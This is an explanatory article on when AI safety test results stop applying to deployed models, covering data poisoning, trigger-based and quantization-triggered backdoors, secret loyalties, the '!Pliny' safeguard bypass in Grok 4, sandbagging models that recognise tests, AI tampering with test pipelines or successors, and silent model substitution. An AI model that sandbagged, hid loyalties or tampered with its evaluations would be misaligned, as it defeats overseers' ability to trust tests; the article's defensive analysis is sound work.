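# Which AI safety test results depend on the model's weights being untampered

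## What a safety test assumes about the model

A safety test, or safety evaluation, of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of trials meant to show whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Testers might ask a language model for help with a biological weapon, have it try to break into a practice computer network, or give it a long programming job and check the code for sabotage. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside auditors run some of their own. Each tester examines one copy of the model, and developers, regulators and customers then use the result to judge the copies that the public uses. Whether the result applies to those copies depends on what happened to the model before, during and after the test.

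### Weights, snapshots and the deployed system

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a comparatively small amount of code that runs them. A training program sets the weights by measuring how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text, changing every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeating this a great many times. The first and longest stage, pre-training, uses trillions of words and word fragments, much of it from the public web. The next stage, post-training, uses smaller and mostly private collections of example answers for the model to imitate, and human or automated ratings that reward some answers and penalise others. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that refuses some requests.

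In conventional software, a developer writes the instructions, and a security tool can flag a line that someone has changed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, that when a model learns a behaviour from planted training data, there is no such line to flag.

Developers save snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. They usually train the model, freeze the weights, evaluate the frozen version, and then let users work with it for months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this sequence with an imaginary coding assistant.

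Users interact with more than a snapshot, however. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the parts of a hosted system that can affect its behaviour: the weights, a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the conversation), a component that retrieves documents, filters that screen for misuse, text-generation settings, the hardware and serving software, and the routing that sends each request to a particular configuration. Providers assemble these parts when a request arrives and change some of them on their own schedules, often keeping the same public name. Here, "tested model" means the snapshot and settings that evaluators tested, and "deployed model" means whatever weights and settings answer users' requests.

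### From "it passed" to "it is safe"

Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a system has some property into two assertions. The first is that someone evaluated a configuration of the system and found the property. The second is that people who later use the system are using that configuration. The split is useful, but the first assertion rests on several assumptions.

- Result: the test software reported that the tested model passed.
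- Tools assumption: the graders, classifiers, reference models and test software are themselves intact.
- Coverage assumption: the situations tested represent those the model will meet in use.
- Origin assumption: nobody secretly shaped the weights before the test.
- Identity assumption: the deployed model is the tested model, or differs from it in no way that matters to the result.
- Conclusion: the deployed model is safe in the respect tested.

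The tools assumption is the easiest to overlook. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. One of the reviewers' many objections was that the case leaves out the test pipeline as a possible target of attack. A model that a company already uses internally may be in a position to alter the test software.

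The origin assumption is needed because no test suite represents every situation in use. If one did, it would expose hidden behaviour no matter who had put it there. Evaluators take samples, and a sample supports a general conclusion only if nobody has arranged for the bad cases to lie outside it. Suppose testers draw *n* prompts at random from some population and see no bad behaviour. If the true rate of bad behaviour is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 prompts with no bad behaviour, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate in that population is below about 3 in 10,000.

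Passing a safety test is useful evidence about accidental faults, but very weak evidence about a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input (the trigger) is present. The trigger can be a string that would almost never turn up in testing by chance, but that the person who planted the backdoor can type whenever they like.

### Presence and absence results

A presence result is a finding, shown by an example, that a model can do or does something. An absence result is a finding that a model cannot or does not do something, inferred from a search that found nothing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that one success proves a capability exists and so sets a lower bound, but failures set no upper bound, because better tools or further training may succeed where the testers did not.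 Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skill, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory errors. When a project called Naptime gave the model better tools without changing its weights, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Absence results are therefore weaker than presence results even for an untampered model, and tampering widens the difference.

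Suppose testers examine one snapshot of a hypothetical model, Larch, and report two findings. In 12 of 40 trials, Larch wrote a working exploit for a known software flaw, which is a presence result. In 10,000 programming tasks, it never inserted a security flaw into the code it delivered, which is an absence result.

Suppose the origin assumption is false because someone planted training data that makes Larch write insecure code whenever a file mentions a certain contractor. The 12 exploits still work, and any precaution based on them is still justified. Every sentence in the testers' write-up is still accurate, but the absence result no longer holds because none of the 10,000 tasks happened to mention the contractor.

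Suppose instead that the snapshot was clean but the identity assumption is false because someone replaced the file on the serving machines a week after the test. Both findings remain true of the snapshot on the testers' disk, but neither is known to apply to the model users can reach. The replacement may write better exploits than Larch or none at all, and its code may or may not be insecure. Even the danger the testers demonstrated can't be assumed to remain, because people who type "Larch" into their software are now using a different model.

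If the tools assumption fails, both findings are in doubt, since a corrupted grader could report false successes as easily as it could miss security holes. The 12 exploits are easier to recheck because they are programs that anyone can run again on a clean machine, without trusting the original grader. Rechecking the absence result means regrading all 10,000 pieces of code with a more trustworthy grader.

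Coverage can fail even without an attacker. If the testers set only short tasks and customers then leave Larch to work for days on whole codebases, the exploits still show the least Larch can do, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that it may perform much better outside the test. The 10,000 short tasks provide little evidence about what Larch can do on longer jobs.

The result "Larch refused to help with a nerve agent" is reassuring because people take it to mean that Larch will always refuse, which is a claim about absence. It is easy to misclassify as a presence result because the test did record a refusal. Most of what people mean when they say that a model passed is also a claim about absence.

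### When each failure happens

| Event | When | What the attacker changes | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before the test | The training data | Origin |
| Weight tampering | Before the test | The weights, directly or by further training | Origin |
| Weight tampering | After the test | The weights, directly or by further training | Identity |
| Substitution | After the test | Which model answers under the tested name | Identity |

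A defence suited to one row may not work for another. In an essay that preceded the IAPS report, Banerjee notes that an attacker with access to the deployment machinery can train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it in. This bypasses every protection the developer applied to the data.

The same change can come after one safety test and before the next. Banerjee (2026) says in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that companies never really finish training their leading models, because they release them in stages and keep updating them. If someone tampers with a model between two tests, the change is therefore a failure of identity for the first test and a failure of origin for the second. A system that keeps learning from its users, the case that worries the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has no fixed version that would separate changes made before a test from changes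 made after it.

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem, in which a program checks a resource and then uses it, but the resource can change in between. In one example, a program with high privileges checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file. The check works correctly, but both steps refer to the file by name, so an attacker who acts between them can make the name point to another file, which the program then alters on the attacker's behalf. Similarly, the weights behind a hosted model's public name can change after a safety test.

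Some of the remedies roughly carry over to AI models. MITRE recommends locking the resource before the check, so that the program uses what it checked, and failing that, shortening the interval between check and use or rechecking afterwards. Its most basic advice is not to check before use at all, which doesn't fix the problem but limits the false sense of security that the check gives. Few people would want to stop testing AI models, since tests do find real dangers, but the concern about false security applies to them too.

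The comparison has limits. In ordinary software, the interval between check and use is often a fraction of a second, so an attacker has to act quickly. A model may stay in service for months after its test, which gives whoever runs the servers ample time to change the weights. Locking the weights before the test also preserves any earlier tampering. If someone poisoned Larch's training data, users would receive the poisoned model exactly as tested.

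### Test recognition and ordinary updates

A model can behave well in a test and badly in use even if nobody has tampered with it. Barnett and Thiergart describe a system that recognises a test of, for example, hacking ability and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. From outside this looks like a backdoor, and it undermines a finding that the model lacks an ability just as badly. But no outsider shaped the weights, and the deployed weights are identical to the tested ones, so comparing the files would reveal no problem. The coverage assumption has failed because the test differed from real use in a way the model responds to.

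Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attacker who inserts a backdoor that activates only when the model sees both signs of an American codebase and a particular string, such as a company name. The developer's tests never contain that string, so the backdoor stays dormant during testing.

An ordinary update can raise the same problem as a substituted model. In April 2025, an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic by putting too much emphasis on users' momentary approval. OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, and as Ristea and Mavroudis observe, anyone who had tested it earlier that week had no way to tell whether the results still held. Nobody had attacked the model, but whether a test result still holds depends on whether the change matters to that result, regardless of the motive.

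The provider's motive affects how hard a change is to detect. Routine updates aren't designed to escape notice, but in what Ristea and Mavroudis call an adversarial concealed update, the provider tunes the new configuration to reproduce the old answers on the questions a checker is likely to ask. Outsiders currently have little information for detecting either kind. *Silent Updates* (2026) found no complete public link between safety test and served version at any of nine developers.

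### Integrity and confidentiality

Information security distinguishes confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (the system works when people need it). Banerjee and Aarne define an AI system's integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. Stealing a copy of Larch's weights breaches confidentiality, but every test result is still true of the model that users reach. An intruder who alters the original weights makes those results unreliable, even without stealing anything.

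The properties interact. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, and that one way to gain this advantage is to test a version of the model without safety training. Testers lose that advantage if someone steals the weights. Their findings about the weights still hold, but no longer support the conclusion about what criminals could do with them.

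Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had too little attention. Outages immediately cost companies revenue, so they have a commercial incentive to protect availability. For confidentiality, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the threats and a framework of defences. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance, although they grant that companies have reputational reasons to care about it. They seem right that such a framework is missing, though RAND's *Model Manipulation* does cover the threat. It describes attackers who alter or replace a pretrained model through suppliers, insiders or stolen credentials, and rates such attacks as moderately difficult and high in consequence.

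*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) tries to make the hidden assumptions of AI testing explicit. For existing models it lists three: that testers have considered every relevant threat, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The list, which the paper describes as non-exhaustive, does not include untampered weights, though the paper mentions the danger of a stolen model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 10% for stating the assumptions its assurance processes depend on, but credits it with some awareness that a model might plant vulnerabilities in the code of its own safeguards.

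Not every safety test silently assumes intact weights, although the evidence above might suggest it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes guiding questions for conformity with the European Union's AI Act, one of which is how a company authenticates, versions and logs updates to pre-trained models "to prevent silent insertion of malicious weights". For a leading general-purpose model, the obvious place for a statement about weight integrity is the developer's own risk report, such as Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.6, but readers have to check each report for one.

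### Attacks and attackers

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect ordinary benchmarks to reveal most sabotage and think states are unlikely to attempt it until AI matters more to weapons and infrastructure.

Subversion comes in three grades. Systematic ideological bias worries the researchers least, because it shows up consistently and evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. A test that finds no broad bias is therefore still fairly reliable even if the model's origin is not what the evaluators assumed. The researchers judge basic backdoors to be feasible already. The most sophisticated grade is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. They say it needs no trigger and works across many situations. They wrote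 that models at the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for this but might gain them in the near future.

Their leading example of a real backdoor is less settled than they make it sound. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Banerjee's earlier essay describes a different case, in which xAI's Grok 4, trained on social media posts full of Pliny's tricks for getting past safeguards, dropped its own safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". Banerjee calls this inadvertent and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning repositories. The Grok case still shows that public text can produce a working backdoor in a commercial model, but it is less clear whether anyone has yet done this on purpose.

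The essay also expresses more doubt about how much damage a basic backdoor can do. Testing before release would probably reveal a backdoor that activates in every American codebase. One that activates on a single obscure string is easy to hide, but it affects only code containing that string.

Opinion on secret loyalties has moved quickly. Banerjee's later post separates three conditions for catastrophic harm. The first is that attackers can train a loyalty into a model, which they already can, or nearly can. The second is that the model is capable enough and well enough placed to act on the loyalty, which he expects once AI can automate AI research. The third, which he is least sure about, is that the model can conceal the loyalty from its overseers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that proof-of-concept loyalties can already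 evade black-box audits (tests that use only inputs and outputs) in models whose weights anyone can download. A behavioural test that finds no secret loyalty is therefore weak evidence today that none exists, at least for those models.

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They think terrorist groups are moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. They also include misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their successors, though Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the models of the time could do this. They leave out financially motivated criminals because ransomware or plain theft pays better.

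An attacker's access determines which assumptions they can break. Someone who can only post text on the web can try to poison the pre-training data, but can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters. An engineer at the developer may have access to the post-training data, the weights or the serving machines. Senior executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so one executive may be able to break the origin, identity and tools assumptions.

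## When the tested model and the deployed model count as the same

Which differences between the tested and deployed models matter depends on what the result measures, and "the same model" can mean at least four things:

- Identical bits: the two weight files match exactly.
- Equal outputs: the same prompt produces the same text, apart from small divergences that come from rounding in the arithmetic.
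- Equal behaviour: individual answers may differ, but over a large set of prompts the two models refuse, comply, succeed and fail at the same rates.
- Equal system: everything that shapes an answer matches, from the weights to the filters and routing.

Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the others. Two services running identical weights can produce different text, and they can refuse very different numbers of requests if only one has a filter.

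### Why identical weights can give different answers

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Evaluators often set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software choose the most probable token every time. Even then, the same weights and prompt often give different answers, because computers round as they calculate and (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests the machine is handling together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies the number of requests, which varies with how busy the service is, as the most common source of these differences.

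Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always at temperature zero. In one example, two runs produced the same text until they reached a point where two words were almost equally likely, and then the answers diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. For a small reasoning model made from DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points on the AIME'24 mathematics competition and about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set of problems. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

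A checker who required the deployed model to repeat the tested model's answers word for word would reject models that nobody had touched. A gap of a few points between a published score and a repeat of the test is also weak evidence that the model has changed, especially if the test is short.

### Which standard each kind of result needs

| Result | What has to match | A change that can spoil it |
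|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate of the model alone | Behaviour on the relevant prompts | Compression |
| Refusal rate of a hosted service | The whole system | A new filter or system prompt |
| Capability score | Behaviour, with the same tools and computing budget | Less time to reason |
| Probe reading | The weights, bit for bit, unless someone revalidates the probe | Almost any update |
| "We found no backdoor" | The weights, bit for bit | Any edit at all |

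Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model introduced earlier, refuses 960 of 1,000 harmful requests. A deployed copy might word its refusals differently, and might answer ten requests that the tested copy refused and refuse ten that the tested copy answered. Its refusal rate would still be 96%. Because a refusal rate is an average, the two copies count as the same for this test if their overall behaviour matches, even if their weights differ.

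Two models can be shown to behave the same only on the prompts tested, so a comparison that finds no difference may have missed one, just as a search for a backdoor can miss it. A finding that a model has no backdoor therefore carries over safely only to a bit-for-bit identical copy, and even then it is only as reliable as the original search.

Which parts of the tested and deployed models must match depends on what the capability score is used for. If the score is meant to show what someone could do with the model, only the weights have to match. Once testers show that Larch can write exploits, anyone who runs the same weights can add the testers' tools and get the same ability, whatever product the weights came in. If the score is meant to describe what customers will get, the tools, the settings and the amount of computation have to match too.

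A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model, for example to detect whether a text is toxic. Its output depends on how one particular set of weights represents information. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained such classifiers on two small Qwen models, then added artificial noise to the internal representations to imitate a model update. At a noise level they describe as 2%, the classifiers' score on a standard measure of how well a classifier tells classes apart fell from about 85% to 50%, which is chance. The classifiers were still highly confident in 72% of their wrong answers, so monitoring only average confidence could miss the failure.

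The 2% figure makes the classifiers look more fragile than they are. In the formula for random noise, the 2% applies to each coordinate separately. One of the models has 896 coordinates, so the total displacement is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, or 60% of the representation's length. The experiment shows that a probe can fail silently, but not how much a real update would disturb one.

Compression provides a more realistic test. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal, in original and compressed copies of several models. The cosine similarity between the original and compressed directions, which is 1 when they are identical, stayed above 0.97 in every compressed copy, including copies that had lost most of their refusals. A probe reading can therefore look unchanged when behaviour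 has changed greatly, so it can't replace a behavioural test of the new copy.

### Compressed copies

Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model takes less memory. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values and is about a quarter the size of the original. Ferrara (2026) writes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that almost every widely used language model runs in compressed form, and that the compressed version usually inherits the original's safety evaluation without being rechecked.

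A quantised copy fails the identical-bits standard by design, and whether it meets the equal-behaviour standard varies from copy to copy. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their own 8-bit and 4-bit copies. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same original weights on the same software, the text was identical every time for the two models checked. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original's word for word, and for between 3% and 10% of prompts the reply changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates moved by about one point, within the margin of error. The 8-bit copies therefore failed the equal-outputs standard but, on these prompts, met the equal-behaviour standard.

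The 4-bit copies were less predictable. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get past a model's safeguards. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy refused 54 prompts that the original had complied with, and complied with only 13 that the original had refused. It also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than its original, but only when Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for it. It then continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant change.

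The shift in refusal depends on which way each weight was rounded, not just on how large the rounding errors were. When Kaya added random errors as large as the real ones, they had almost no effect on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour, and halving or doubling them scaled the change roughly in proportion. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, didn't shift refusal in either model, so the label "4-bit" isn't enough to tell whether a model's refusal rate has changed.

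Checking that the copy still writes well doesn't show that it is as safe as the original either. Kadadekar compared quality and safety scores across 51 combinations of model and compression level. In nine of them, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved while refusals fell by between 12 and 68 points. In the worst case, a copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher for similarity to reference answers while its refusal rate dropped by 68 points. Seven of the nine came from two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Q4_K_M again did much better, and its refusal rate, as scored by the AI judge, never changed by more than 3 points. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) similarly reports that a model's robustness on medical knowledge questions did not predict the robustness of its refusals. It also reports that the differences between models were larger than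 any change compression produced.

These models are small, with at most about 7 billion weights. Larger models may tolerate rounding better, but a developer who wants to rely on that can rerun the safety test on the compressed copy. Rerunning the test costs far less than training the model.

#### Models that misbehave only once compressed

The changes described so far are accidental, but *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) introduced an attack for language models in which someone publishes a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves after the user compresses it.

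The attack is possible because rounding can give different weights the same compressed value. In simple schemes, that value is *s* × round(*w*/*s*), where *w* is the original weight and *s* is the spacing between allowed values. With a spacing of 0.1, weights of 0.16 and 0.24 both become 0.2. Across billions of weights, a huge number of full-precision models have the same compressed copy, and these models may behave differently. An attacker can look for one that passes every test but whose compressed copy does something harmful.

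In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built translation models of this kind. At full precision, the models never confused friendly and hostile forces in the English-to-Ukrainian test messages, but after compression they reversed the two in up to 85% of cases. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the corruption easier to train. The effect also did not always survive when the user chose a compression method the attacker had not planned for. An outsider who publishes a model has to guess which method the user will choose, though an insider may know it.

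That attack breaks the origin assumption. The compression step can also introduce the fault by itself, which breaks the identity assumption instead. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a corrupted compression tool that plants a backdoor through its choice of rounding. The tool leaves the full-precision file unchanged, so testing that file more thoroughly would not reveal the backdoor.

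If outsiders could redo the compression and get the same file, they could at least confirm that nobody had interfered with that step. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked how often this is possible for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. They examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of GGUF files, and none recorded everything needed to redo the compression. Part of the reason is that the format has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect the rounding. For four collections that disclosed more than most, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files bit for bit. So the copies are often reproducible in principle, and better record-keeping would fix much of the problem.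 However, if a model was built to misbehave when compressed, a faithfully compressed copy of it would still pass such a check.

### Merged adapters and earlier snapshots

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model, perhaps to teach it a company's house style. Suppose *W* is one of the model's tables of weights and *A* is the adapter's correction to it. The serving software can compute *Wx* and *Ax* separately for each input *x* and add the results, or the developer can merge the tables into one, *W* + *A*, before serving. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, because (*W* + *A*)*x* = *Wx* + *Ax*.

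Suppose testers examined Larch with a customer-service adapter attached, and the company then merged the adapter into the model's weights to save time. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, so most test results carry over. If the testers had examined Larch without the adapter, the results might not carry over, because the adapter may have changed the model's behaviour a great deal. The merged weight file differs from the tested files in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires someone to know which files went into the merge and repeat it. If the company also compresses the merged model, compression may change its behaviour, so it makes sense to test the final file.

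An earlier snapshot of the same model is a less obvious mismatch, because it shares a name and most of its training history with the released model. Its test results are evidence about the model at that point in training, and later training can add abilities or weaken refusals. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues with a proof and experiments that tests of a model's visible answers cannot guarantee that it will remain aligned after an update.

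Testing several snapshots and reporting the highest score can still be useful if the aim is caution, because that score is more likely to overstate the released model's abilities than to understate them. According to *Silent Updates*, Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety document that accompanies the release) that it evaluated the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous capabilities, the card gives the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so those scores don't describe the model that customers use.

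OpenAI released a different o3 model from the one that earned its famous benchmark score. In December 2024, the non-profit ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its set of reasoning puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% within a fixed budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released the following April scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

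OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, that users would have less computation available than the preview had, and that it had tuned the release for chat and other products. Unlike the preview, the release could also handle images. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but had not trained the release directly on it. Because all of these changed at once, we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed to the difference in results. At the high reasoning setting, the closest to the preview's conditions, the release returned no answer to most of the puzzles, so the two models can't be compared like for like.

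Neither organisation hid the change, and ARC Prize added a notice to its original post on the day of the release. But anyone who remembered "o3 scored 88%" and bought access in April was relying on a result for a model they could not buy. The preview's score overstated the released model's ability, so a safety precaution based on it would have been stricter than necessary. A refusal rate measured on the preview could have been too high or too low for the released model, because tuning a model for chat could move its refusals either way.

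### Names that point to successive models

Customers usually request a hosted model by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024, and *Silent Updates* counts ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A company that tested deepseek-chat at the start of that period and kept using the same name would have ended up using a series of models it had never tested.

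DeepSeek recorded these changes in its public release notes, and Anthropic and Google also warn customers that some of their model names can switch to a different version. Aliases are useful to the many customers who want the newest version without editing their code. But a test result reported under an alias may not apply to the model that the alias later points to. Only two of the nine developers in the study publish a central list of the dated snapshot each alias currently points to.

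A dated model name is better than an undated one, but two systems with the same dated name may still differ. In June 2026, *The Name Is Not the Model*, a forum study, sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview both directly through Google and through the reseller OpenRouter. The instructions and visible settings were the same. A panel of eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. A large gap remained between two routes that reported an identical dated version.

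Requests under that dated version also gave compliance rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19% over twelve days. With 100 prompts, chance alone would typically move a rate near 57% by about 5 points, so it is unlikely to explain the fall to 19%. Between the first two runs, 36 individual decisions flipped while the total stayed at 57, much as in Kaya's 8-bit copies. The author presents the study as proof that such gaps can occur and doesn't estimate how common they are. The study covers one model name, one reseller and an unusual system prompt that pushed the model to be as helpful as possible. The cause is unknown, and Google may have served the same weights throughout, with different instructions or filters around them.

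### The same weights behind different filters

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Its June 2026 launch announcement describes Claude Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model" as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of approved users. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blogger's summary of a later Anthropic document, says that the two have identical weights. That is the natural reading of Anthropic's phrase, although the announcement does not mention weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of one model.

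Separate AI classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model with different weights, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Whether a test result for one product applies to the other depends on where the tested property comes from. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deception, on Mythos 5. Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This inference is sound for a tendency that comes from the weights, provided the extra classifiers don't alter it much. For requests that reach Opus 4.8, the relevant evidence is the assessment of Opus 4.8.

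Misuse results don't transfer in the same way. Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests. That result depends on the classifiers as well as the weights, so it provides no reassurance about Mythos 5, whose users have the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Evidence of dangerous ability does carry over from Mythos 5 to Fable 5, because anyone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers reaches the same model. Comparing weight files would reveal no difference between the two products, even though they refuse hacking requests at very different rates.

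### What outsiders can check

Developers know, or can find out, which files they tested and which they serve. In August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much of this an outsider can establish. It covers nine developers that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosting companies that serve models from several developers. The scorecard has 29 questions for developers, about topics such as version names, change logs and the link between safety tests and served models, and another four for hosts.

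One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary customer access. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so no one measured how closely two raters would agree. When all the companies scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for a counterexample, which makes the zeros more trustworthy than the finer differences in the rankings.

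All nine developers give their models dated or versioned names, and seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes a complete link between the names and the results. Only Anthropic identifies the tested snapshot by a name that customers can also request, and the researchers count this link as partial because some scores come from several snapshots. Even with Anthropic's models, an outsider can't trace an answer back to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it.

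OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for models it calls "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card does not state which dated snapshot produced the scores. A customer who fixes the version in their software therefore still can't tell whether the published results are for that version.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI tested one model and served another. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score reflects missing public disclosure and does not indicate misconduct. A developer may keep exact internal records without publishing them. The scorecard also can't detect when a developer with impeccable documents serves a different model from the one they describe.

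A second study, presented at ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and found that none of the 13 had a complete public record connecting the evaluation to the served system. The researchers also ran four small tests of live services from the outside. One examined answers that steer a user away from a dangerous request without refusing it, which a simple count of refusals may misclassify. The others compared DeepSeek V3 across access points, compared languages within a single deployment, and repeated fixed questions for 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four. The variation across languages can occur without any change of model, and could just as well be a failure of the coverage assumption. The researchers could not determine what caused the differences because there was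 no public record of what was running.

Hosts also add uncertainty, because several companies may serve the same open model in different forms. Of the seven hosts in the scorecard, only Together AI discloses compression for individual models. It serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without stating the precision. Because 4-bit copies can behave so differently, a safety result from one host is weak evidence about the other.

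Replicate, another host, shows that a much tighter link between the tested and deployed models is practical. It labels every deployed version with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the content, and keeps old versions available. A tester can publish the hash with the results, and a customer can later request that exact version, even if the model's name now points to a different one. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it displays.

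## Substituted models and how outsiders can detect them

Customers can't see which weights produced an answer, but they can compare the answers they receive with answers from a trusted copy of the promised model. This catches many providers who use a substitute model for a large share of answers to save money. It rarely catches a provider who uses one for very few answers, and it can't catch a provider who uses one only for customers who aren't testing.

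### Definition, forms and motives

A language model gives every possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* some probability. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write P_spec for the probabilities of the model that the provider promised, P_alt for those of some other model, and P_actual for those of the service that users reach. The provider is honest if P_actual equals P_spec on the prompts users send, and has substituted the model if the two differ on some of them. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, add a routing function *q*(*x*), the probability that the provider sends prompt *x* to the other model:

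P_actual(*y*|*x*) = (1 − *q*(*x*)) × P_spec(*y*|*x*) + *q*(*x*) × P_alt(*y*|*x*)

In full substitution, the probability *q* that another model answers is 1 for every prompt. In partial substitution, it is a fraction such as 0.1. In targeted substitution, it is high for certain prompts or users and zero otherwise. The other model can be a smaller model, or a compressed or retrained version of the promised one. Zhu and colleagues also count a hidden system prompt as substitution.

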